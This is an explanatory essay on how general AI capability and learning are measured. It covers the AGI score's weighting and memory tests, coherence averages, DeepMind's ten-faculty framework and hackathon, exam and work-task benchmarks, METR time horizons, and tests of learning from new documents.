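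An error count roughly measures how much feedback a learner needed, like the counts Stake used with schoolchildren and the action counts in ARC-AGI-3. The card test is much narrower than ARC-AGI-3, however. Descriptions of the test in a model's training data would also reveal the likely rules, although GPT-5 still scored zero.

### How a system that retains nothing could score 90%

The total is a simple sum, so a system that forgot everything at the end of each session could still score 90% by getting full marks on the other nine abilities, which are worth 10% each. If it also failed the card test, it would score 89%. H.M., whose reasoning and older knowledge survived his memory loss, could in principle have come close to that.

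Hendrycks and colleagues give the 90% case themselves, saying that such a system would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". They recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part. That comparison is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores, because the total can stay high even when one essential ability is missing.

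The Center for AI Safety has a better reason for its equal weights. Among people, fluid reasoning predicts performance on many other tests, which might justify giving it more weight. But the Center notes that this correlation may not hold for AI systems, so it gives each ability 10% to reflect its uncertainty. Equal weights are still a judgement about what matters. A person who could neither see nor hear would lose at least 20 points, however well she learned, and would rank below the system that retained nothing.

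In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that an ability should get more weight the more other abilities depend on it. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. This is a good argument for giving memory storage more weight, but Reynolds's sample weights give it less. They raise reasoning to 14% and cut storage to 7%, so a system that retained nothing could now score 93%. GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 64%.

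This happens because Reynolds bases the weights largely on how strongly each ability correlates with g among people. An ability can be indispensable, as lungs are for running, and still explain little of the difference between people. Reynolds presents the weights as illustrative and wants experiments on AI systems to replace them eventually. Those experiments would weaken one ability at a time and measure how much the others suffer, which would be a much better basis for weighting than human correlations.

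Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix most of GPT-5's weaknesses, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model needs some success on the storage tasks to score above 90%, and more than half of the storage points to score above 95%.

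### A score that penalises gaps

Another remedy is to change how the ten scores are combined. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple average lets a strength in one area make up for a complete failure in another. Fourati uses a family of averages that punish low scores to different degrees. If *s* is a system's percentage score on an ability, then:

*M*(*p*) = (average of *s*^*p* over the ten abilities)^(1/*p*)

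When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at 0, so the geometric mean is used there. At −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean. For example, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18, while two scores of 50 give 50 for all three.

Fourati doesn't choose a single value of *p*. The coherence score is the average height of the curve between −1 and 1:

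coherence score = ½ ∫ *M*(*p*) d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

The next table shows Fourati's results, which use the 58% score first published for GPT-5. The last column shows the same formula's result for a system with full marks on everything except memory storage.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Full marks except storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% | 25% |
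| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% | 38% |

A score of 38% is a more sensible warning about such a system than 90%. But the formula gives learning no special weight, so a system that learned perfectly but could not hear would also score 38%.

The exact figures also depend on an arbitrary choice. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. Replacing them with 1%, which is still almost no memory, would raise GPT-5's coherence score from 24% to about 36%. In Fourati's example of a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on storage and is otherwise unchanged, the ordinary average rises only 3 points, to 61%, but the coherence score rises to about 55%. GPT-5's coherence score is therefore low mostly because it scores zero on storage.

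Fourati cites GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 scores, about 10% for one version and 18% for another, as support for the 24% figure. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test whether a system retains anything.

Fourati also calls 24% an upper bound, because the ten scores are averages that can hide failures. With a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%, entirely because of its zero on the card test and its half marks on induction. This exaggerates the gap between GPT-5 and people, because it treats a zero as almost no ability, when a zero on one of the smaller tasks often means only that the system missed the pass mark. For example, GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, but Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 70.8% on part of one of the required benchmarks, where people average 88.9% and the pass mark is 80%.

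### Can long contexts and search disguise a missing memory?

GPT-5 had no long-term memory, but it could discuss a document from much earlier in a conversation because the whole document stayed in its context, which is closer to working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this use of a strength to cover for a weakness a "capability contortion". Khoja and Hiscott say it gives a false impression of long-term memory and becomes impractical over weeks or months. Long contexts take a lot of computation to process, and the model may fail to pick out the relevant information in them.

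Search can hide two weaknesses in a model. A model that looks up a fact may be unable to recall it reliably, even though the fact was in its training data. It may also have no lasting record of its own experience, such as what a user told it last month, which a search engine can't supply. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real solution might be to add a module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

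The experiments described earlier support only part of this argument. Dennis and colleagues showed how much a model forgets when summaries replace a long conversation, but Mirtaheri and colleagues found that context helped a model more than weight updates did. A system can therefore learn a great deal from context, though it can easily lose knowledge kept there.

One reply is that the tools are part of the system, so switching them off tests something nobody uses. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why the test bans search but lets a model reason in writing before it answers, since that also uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. The post adds that an AGI might consist of several parts, none intelligent alone, so a tester who disabled one would wrongly fail the whole system.

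It is reasonable to treat search differently from written reasoning, because a search engine can supply facts the system has never encountered, while written reasoning adds no outside information. A test of what a system has learned should exclude those facts. But this doesn't justify excluding notes that the system wrote itself, because they contain only what it recorded from its own experience.

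Commercial systems, including those that use Anthropic's memory tool, can now keep notes in text files. Such notes could handle the tasks behind at least 5 of the 10 storage points: following preferences, applying procedures, and recalling stories, past conversations and short passages. The paper bans "external tools (e.g., internet search)" but doesn't specify whether notes count as one. If the tester allows notes, a model that scored zero might earn several of these points without any change to its weights; otherwise it would still score zero.

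People use the whole system, so a model's own notes should count towards its score, but testers should also report the score without them. Counting the notes would require harder tasks. A model can save a phone number to a file after seeing it once, so reciting the number two days later would mainly show that the model had saved the file and found it again. Following a user's preferences without a reminder is a better test, because the model has to recognise when an old instruction applies.

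A model with a place to store preferences won't necessarily use them well. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says that GPT-6 Astra meets the analyst firm's definition of AGI, but that today's models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months. That is an analyst's judgement, not a test result. The storage tasks could check it, although their longest delay is a week.

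### Grading by hand

The AGI score is based on a list of tasks with examples, and a person has to run and grade many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because developers can train a model on a fixed set of questions, while a human tester can rephrase questions, invent new ones, and use better benchmarks as they appear. They also treat many existing benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient, so a high score on one doesn't automatically earn the points.

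The drawback is that two careful testers can get different totals for the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and expect readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says the CHC model gives the score a structure that its proponents can't revise, but notes that they still choose the weights, the memory conditions and how to combine the results. The structure isn't fully independent of them either, because McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, also co-wrote the 2018 revision of the model that separated storage from retrieval.

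These choices made little difference to the conclusion for a model such as GPT-5, whose weaknesses were obvious. They would matter much more for a system scoring around 90%, where a ruling on saved notes could change the score by 5 points. Anyone who publishes a new score should therefore say what the system could save between sessions, how many times it saw the material and what it did during the delay.

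## Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 lists ten "faculties", including learning, memory and reasoning. The Center for AI Safety's score, by contrast, has a single category for taking in new material and keeping it. Under the framework, testers compare a system with people on each faculty, so strong reasoning can't make up for weak learning. But the framework is a plan for building tests, not a finished benchmark, and it doesn't specify how much practice a system should get before testers measure what it has learned.

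### The ten faculties

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing images, sounds, text and other input |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge or skills through experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Storing information and retrieving it later |
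| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's own abilities and monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions to problems in particular domains |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding appropriately |

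The last two are composites, which use several of the other faculties together. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test this.

Google DeepMind drew the list from experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind. The list can therefore include faculties that factor analysis could miss because people hardly differ in them.

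The framework classifies some abilities in unexpected ways. It places fluid reasoning under problem solving, which according to the paper relies heavily on planning, reasoning and in-context learning. An ARC puzzle or a Raven's matrix would therefore count towards problem solving, and a high score would be only indirect evidence about reasoning or learning. The framework treats working memory as an executive function. It doesn't include speed as a faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware, but the paper recommends measuring it separately.

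### Six kinds of learning

Burnell and colleagues define six kinds of learning but give no sample test items. The items below are illustrations, and the last column lists what a tester could count as experience.

| Kind of learning | What the learner does | Possible test item | Experience to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept formation | Picks out the key features of a category | Sort invented animals into two species | Labelled examples |
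| Associative | Learns which things go together | Match unfamiliar symbols to sounds | Pairings presented |
| Reinforcement | Learns from rewards and punishments | Find a safe route through rooms where wrong doors cost points | Attempts |
| Observational | Learns by watching others | Operate an invented machine after watching someone use it | Demonstrations |
| Procedural | Acquires a skill by practising it | Steer a cursor whose controls are reversed | Practice trials |
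| Language | Learns vocabulary and grammar, including programming languages | Translate sentences from an invented language | Sentences studied |

The framework has no equivalent of the last column, which can change a result. Suppose an examiner teaches 40 words of an invented language. The median adult knows 12 of them after one pass through the list and 34 after five. A system that knows 8 after one pass and 38 after five is below the median at first and above it later, so its learning score would depend on when the examiner stopped.

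The paper requires that people and systems get the same instructions, including any worked examples, so their experience during the test is roughly equal. Their priors still differ, because a model trained on hundreds of real languages has far more knowledge to draw on when learning an invented one than an adult who speaks one or two.

A learner can also be good at one of the six kinds of learning and bad at another. Burnell and colleagues note that in people, learning a skill is separable from learning facts, as H.M.'s progress at mirror tracing showed. A system might likewise learn well from demonstrations and badly from rewards, and a single score for learning would hide the difference.

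It may be harder to separate learning from reasoning. The paper describes concept formation as abstracting the key features of objects and events, and inductive reasoning as drawing general conclusions from particular observations. Someone who sorts invented animals correctly after six examples has done both. A tester could partly separate them by telling one group the rule and having another discover it. If a system applies the rule well when told it but needs many examples to discover it, its difficulty is in the discovery. It could still have trouble forming good hypotheses, which is a kind of reasoning, or using the evidence.

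### Failing to learn and forgetting

The distinction between learning and memory is easier to test. In this framework, learning is acquiring knowledge and memory is maintaining it. A system that can recall what it already knew but can't update that knowledge has failed to learn. If a system acquires knowledge and later loses it, its memory has failed.

A tester can distinguish trouble learning from forgetting by asking the same questions twice. Suppose two systems are each taught 40 new words. The first gets 10 right immediately afterwards and 10 the next day, so it has trouble learning. The second gets 38 right at first and 5 the next day, so it learned well and then forgot. If the tester asked only on the second day, the better learner would look worse.

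A language model with fixed weights and no saved notes resembles the second system, so it could score well on learning and very badly on memory in DeepMind's framework. Burnell and colleagues say that a robust system should be able to learn new knowledge and skills and retain them over time. Checking whether a system can do this therefore means looking at both scores.

### Results count, whatever the mechanism

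Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how. Terms such as "short-term memory" describe mechanisms in the human brain, which an AI system may not share. Improvement at a task counts as learning whether it comes from changed weights, a longer context or a file of notes.

For the same reason, the researchers recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may not be separable. Testing the model alone would also be a poor guide to how people will experience the product. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

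Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test, for example if a system looks up the answers to a quiz meant to test how much history it remembers. The paper leaves such cases to the designers of each test. Giving people the same tools, as the paper requires, doesn't always solve this problem, because almost anyone with a notebook could reproduce 40 new words the next day.

### From scores to percentiles

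The evaluation has three stages:

1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, aim at particular abilities, and vary in format and in how hard people find them. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
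3. Calculate, for each faculty, the percentage of those people that the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 people. A system outperforms 990 of them in reasoning, 300 in learning and 900 in each of the other eight faculties. Its average percentile is about 85, but the framework doesn't average across faculties. Burnell and colleagues would say this system has a significant cognitive weakness, because it is below the human median in learning, and would expect it to struggle in at least some real-world situations.

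To be above the median on all ten faculties, the system would have to outscore about 200 more people in learning. A more demanding profile puts the system at the 99th percentile on all ten. Even then, the paper calls for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

Percentiles make very different tasks comparable by turning each result into a rank among people, but a rank doesn't show how large a difference is. Suppose adults learn 10 new words an hour on average, and their rates follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1 word, a system at the 30th percentile learns about 9.5 words an hour, or 5% below average. If the standard deviation is 4 words, a system at the same percentile learns about 7.9 words an hour, or 21% below average.

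This matters for learning because people may not differ much in how fast they learn. The mathematics students in Simpson and colleagues' study improved at very similar rates. If adults in general do too, a trivial difference in learning rate or random variation in a system's answers could move the system far up or down the ranking. The paper recommends reporting the uncertainty in every score, but testers should also publish the raw learning rates. At the top of the scale, a system that learns ten times as fast as the best person gets the same percentile as one that is barely faster.

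*Pathways to AGI* (2026) objects more generally to comparing models with people. It argues that a single measure is a poor proxy for the variety of human competence, and that tests leave out the changing constraints and competing values of real life. A profile with ten scores largely addresses the first objection but not the second. Burnell and colleagues agree that a company should also test a system on the work it will do.

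### How it differs from Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind had already published *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, in 2023. *Levels of AGI* rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance ranges from "emerging" to "superhuman", and generality distinguishes systems built for a narrow task from those that handle a wide range of tasks. A general system should be able to learn new skills, but this ability isn't rated separately. The system in the example above would get an overall level, which would not show that learning had held it back.

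The two frameworks also compare systems with different groups of people. The 2023 levels use adults who have the relevant skill, while the new profiles use a cross-section of educated adults. A program that translates Finnish badly could outperform nearly everyone in a typical cross-section, because so few people know any Finnish, yet be far worse than an average translator. A cross-section makes more sense for testing how well a system learns an invented language, since nobody already knows it.

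### The missing tests and the hackathon

Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. To help fill these gaps, Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle launched a hackathon with $200,000 in prizes alongside the paper. It had one track for each of the four faculties and a fifth for executive functions. The two best entries in each track were to receive $10,000 each, and the four best overall $25,000 each.

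GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, won one of the grand prizes, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece promoting no-code software. The article also reports complaints that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. These complaints are a good reason to insist on the independent audits that the framework calls for, although a test isn't necessarily bad because an AI wrote it.

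*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by a winner in the executive functions track, describes a set of games called Turn Bench. In half of them, the player commands three creatures in a battle and must discover which types beat which. In one game, the model Qwen3-30B found the ideal match-up on its third turn, then tried its other creatures for about ten turns, rediscovering what it had already found. When it finally committed to a plan, the game reversed which types were stronger, and the model didn't adapt.

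The game's designer attributes poor performance to weak working memory and inflexibility, which are failures of executive function. But players also have to work out from wins and losses which creature to use, and that is reinforcement learning by DeepMind's definition. The designer could have entered the same game in the learning track, and a low score doesn't show which faculty failed.

Turn Bench won a prize but is still far from a cognitive profile. Its five human testers found the battle games trivial, which suggests that people do well at them, but percentiles based on five people can only be multiples of 20. The designer also doubts that scores on the games predict performance on real tasks.

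Another entry in the same track, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), has models plan employees' shifts and scores each plan against the best possible one. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 84.2 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 averaged 71.4. On the largest schedules, with up to 3,360 slots to fill, they scored 53.8 and 31.2. There are no human scores to compare these with, so nobody can convert them into percentiles.

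None of these accounts describes a winning design from the learning track or reports how models and people scored on one, so they give no reason to think the hackathon closed the gap in tests of learning.

The framework paper also includes no profile of a real system, only three hypothetical ones. A real profile would require human scores for all ten faculties. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a controller for AI agents and uses the ten faculties as a checklist of what the controller affects. It marks learning as out of scope because the current version is frozen, and it gives no percentiles for the full set.

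*We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's next benchmark on Kaggle, which has 544 prompts and measures reliability. It checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The results could help testers estimate how much a system's scores vary by chance, but a model could pass without learning anything new.

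## Exams, work tasks and time horizons

Google DeepMind's framework has not yet produced a profile of a real model, so people who want to show that a model is generally capable usually cite tests of what it can already do. Three of the best known are Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions; GDPval, which compares models' work with that of professionals; and the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. None of them measures how much experience a system needed to acquire its skills. Some researchers think this doesn't matter, because a system that can already do nearly everything has little left to learn.

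### Expert questions

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover more than 100 subjects. To answer one question, a model has to know how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. The rest need a short answer, which another model compares with the answer key.

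Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which partly explains why all scores at launch were below 10%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 44.4% without tools and 51.4% with search and code, though today's leading models are newer. The organisers published no score for people, and nobody is an expert in 100 subjects. The answer key also has errors. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research.

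A correct exam answer shows that a model had stored a fact or could work it out, but not whether the fact appeared in its pretraining data once or a thousand times. The exam can't measure learning during the test either, because each question appears only once and the model gets no feedback.

### Professional work products

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes a person about seven hours. The model receives instructions and reference files and returns a finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the model's work with a human expert's version, without knowing which is which.

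The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with 47.6%, and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026. These results are also old, but the standard is demanding because the model is compared with people who do the job for a living.

However, the model does not have to learn that job. The instructions supply most of the context, the model gets no feedback on its first draft, and doing one task doesn't help with the next. OpenAI found that GPT-5 did worse with much shorter prompts that left out details such as where to find the relevant data. An employee would learn many of these details from colleagues in the first few weeks.

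Producing good work also doesn't prove that a system can replace the worker. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats economic definitions of AGI as undecided until there is evidence of AI substituting for labour. More recent results from one workplace are less favourable than GDPval's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's index of general capability.

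### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation, which has three steps:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful contractors' times.
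2. The AI system attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.

One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the system should complete 80% of 2-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours. It should complete 20% of 32-hour tasks.

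The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a system can complete, not how long the system works. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with a 2-hour horizon also can't do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded on every attempt at a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

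Time horizons have grown very quickly. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who helped introduce the measure at METR, reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

| Date | Model | Time horizon |
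|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2.3 hours |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4.9 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

METR considered its previous task set unreliable above 16 hours, so it added longer and more open-ended tasks for the November results, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Faisal, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with seven in the original paper.

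The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. In the task set METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

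Equal multiples of human time also do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

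### A newcomer's week or an employee's day

METR's contractors average about five years of relevant experience but are new to the particular project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the project would usually be much faster, because a newcomer has to spend part of their time learning how the code is organised and why.

The measured length of a task can depend heavily on who is timed. Ziegler and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a code repository's maintainers to fix the same issues. If that ratio held for a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours, a maintainer would need between 2 and 8 hours. A model that can do "a week's work" by a freelancer's standards might then be doing a day's work or less by the standards of the company's own staff. The ratio comes from a few issues in one repository and would be lower for work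 that needs little background.

It may also explain part of a dispute about whether the horizons are realistic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observes in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work. If the companies' figures refer to employees who know the code, a gap of 5 to 18 times would appear even if the models performed equally well in both settings. That would still leave a gap of roughly two to seven times at OpenAI. This remaining gap is uncertain because Naam's benchmark estimates are converted from Epoch's index, not measured directly by METR. Naam attributes it to real work being messier than tasks a program can score, which fits METR's finding that agents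 do worse on messier tasks.

### Learning during a long task

Long tasks do require some learning. METR's typical multi-hour task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that couldn't learn about the system while debugging it would probably fail.

But the score doesn't separate this learning from prior skill. An agent that already knows the software framework a task uses gets the same score as one that learns it from the documentation in an hour.

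METR's observations suggest that prior skill accounts for a good deal of the agents' success. METR attributes their speed largely to taking fewer actions than people, because they can often write working code at the first attempt and need to look up fewer things. This is to be expected from a system that already knows the tools, but it isn't conclusive, since a fast learner would also need fewer attempts.

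A tester could separate the two by building a second version of each task around an invented framework of equal complexity. The drop in success between versions would show how much the agent had relied on familiar tools, and the amount of documentation it read would roughly measure its experience. Testers could also give an agent several tasks in the same codebase and see whether it improves, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did on a small scale. METR's six runs per task are independent, so what an agent learns in one can't help it in the next.

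### The case for measuring breadth alone

Someone who needs a Finnish contract translated has no reason to prefer a translator who learned Finnish in one year to an equally good one who took five. Most people who use AI likewise have no reason to care how efficiently it learned a skill, so Chollet's objection that developers can raise skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge matters little to them.

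The case is stronger for AI than for people. Each human translator has to learn Finnish separately, but a developer can train a model once and run millions of copies, so even very inefficient learning may cost little per user. And the more tasks a system has already mastered, the less often users will need it to learn a new one.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make the most developed version of this case in *On the Measure of a Model*. They argue that evaluation should rest on generality, meaning how broadly and reliably a system performs, and that "intelligence" adds nothing useful. Their first evidence is that models' results on ARC-AGI don't match their results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. A company choosing a chatbot by its ARC score could choose badly. However, this comparison covers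 a limited set of models, and LMArena measures what people like, which isn't always what is most useful.

Dhar and colleagues identify three assumptions behind tests of intelligence. The first, generality, is that a system should do well across many tasks. The second, stability, is that some fixed set of tasks can represent its ability. The third, realism, is that one underlying property, intelligence, explains its success. They keep generality and reject stability and realism.

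Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers designing robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, and it can play them all. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", but the sports make incompatible demands that no such property can satisfy. They conclude that one can pursue generality without assuming stability or realism. However, they stipulate the third engineer's failure rather than demonstrate it. The first robot's success also depends on its engineer knowing in advance that polo would be on the list. It would be as unprepared for lacrosse as the second robot was for polo.

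### Generality as a multitask problem

Dhar and colleagues define a system's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, *Q*. They add that an average isn't enough, because a system that fails only the easiest tasks could have the same average as one that fails only the hardest. A tester should therefore plot success against difficulty. METR's curve is such a plot, with difficulty measured by how long a task takes a human.

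To summarise the plot, they use a formula based on earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. If *ψ*(*d*) is the success rate at difficulty *d*, and *m* is the average difficulty weighted by success, then:

spread² = ∫ (*d* − *m*)² · *ψ*(*d*) d*d*

generality = 1 / spread

A high value means successes are concentrated in a narrow range of difficulty, ideally the easy end. The value is useful for detecting erratic systems but misleading on its own. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder would count as about 32 times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. The value therefore needs to be reported with a measure of how much the system can do.

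They also draw support from multitask learning, the study of systems that learn many tasks together. They argue that testing on *n* independent tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating general performance by a factor of about √*n*. For instance, if a system's true accuracy typically varies by 20 percentage points from task to task, the error is about 10 points with 4 tasks and about 2 points with 100.

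That is a good reason to test broadly. But the proof's further conclusion, that the error keeps shrinking as the tester adds questions to the same tasks, is wrong. Ten thousand questions about contract law give a precise score for contract law but no information about plumbing. Only testing more kinds of task can reduce the error that comes from leaving some out.

Even the correct part of the result holds only if future tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones. It doesn't show how quickly a system would learn a task from outside *Q*. Dhar and colleagues suggest a connection between breadth and learning efficiency, since people who have learned many things often become better at learning new ones. If the same is true of AI systems, breadth would be evidence of learning efficiency, but checking this requires measuring learning directly.

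### Tasks that are not on the list

A list of tasks can't cover tasks that don't exist yet. Dhar and colleagues reply that testers can add new tasks as they emerge. This keeps the test up to date, but it doesn't help a system handle a new task when it first appears.

METR's November results show how much adding a new kind of task can change an assessment of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving at evaluation design, where METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models as borderline. A year ago, models were clearly below the bar. These failures may reflect poor judgement more than slow learning, but nobody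 could have predicted them from the older software tasks alone.

A stronger reply is that developers can't supply some knowledge in advance. Pretraining can't include a decision that a team made yesterday, the habits of a particular customer, or the reasons behind a company's private code. METR notes that most real work draws on this kind of context. Contractors and maintainers both had general programming skill, so much of the 5-to-18-fold gap between them presumably came from what the maintainers had learned on the job. A system with every skill on the list would still have to learn this context in each new job.

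A user can supply some of this context in a prompt, so breadth and a good set of documents may be enough in practice. Researchers could test this by taking systems with similar breadth scores but different scores on a test of learning, and giving them several months of work in organisations whose records none of them had seen. If adding the learning score to the breadth score did not improve predictions of performance in the tenth week, buyers could ignore the learning score. If the better learners performed as well as the others at first but better later, breadth would not be enough. The researchers would also need to record how much help each system received, because a system may seem not to need learning when colleagues write all its notes.

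## Tests of learning from new material and past attempts

An agent may have to learn during a long software task, but its score also reflects what it already knew. Several benchmarks from 2026 separate the two by running the same system twice, once with new material or past experience and once without. They show that AI systems do learn after training, though often much less than they could. In one comparison covering six kinds of work, the best system achieved about a quarter of the improvement available to it. The models in these studies are all older than GPT-6 Astra, so today's best models may do better.

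### A rulebook the model has never seen

The simplest test of learning gives a model an unfamiliar text and tasks that depend on it. Machine Translation from One Book, a 2023 benchmark, did this with a grammar of Kalamang, a New Guinea language with fewer than 200 speakers. A person who had studied the same materials translated better than the best models of the time.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks. Experts invented some of the material, such as the laws of a fictional country. They also altered some real material and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. In one task, the model receives the manual for a drone-delivery system and has to plan an urgent delivery of hazardous goods. The user tells it to bypass the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but its alternative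 plan left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance, which the manual describes.

GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 23.7%, and the ten models tested averaged 17.2%. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so nearly all the successes depended on the new material.

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. A typical task has 16 or 17 requirements, and a solution that misses any of them gets no credit. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about a quarter of the tasks. Failures probably cluster, so the true rate for GPT-5.1 is likely lower than 92%, but its score doesn't mean it failed to learn three-quarters of the material. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed solutions broke format instructions, which has little to do with learning, though these solutions often had other errors too.

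*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traces 95.5% of the grading requirements to the task or its documents and classes only 0.4% as impossible to derive from them. This largely rules out the concern that the tasks unfairly require things the documents never mentioned. The paper also reports that twelve methods for helping models learn from a document improved little on supplying the whole text.

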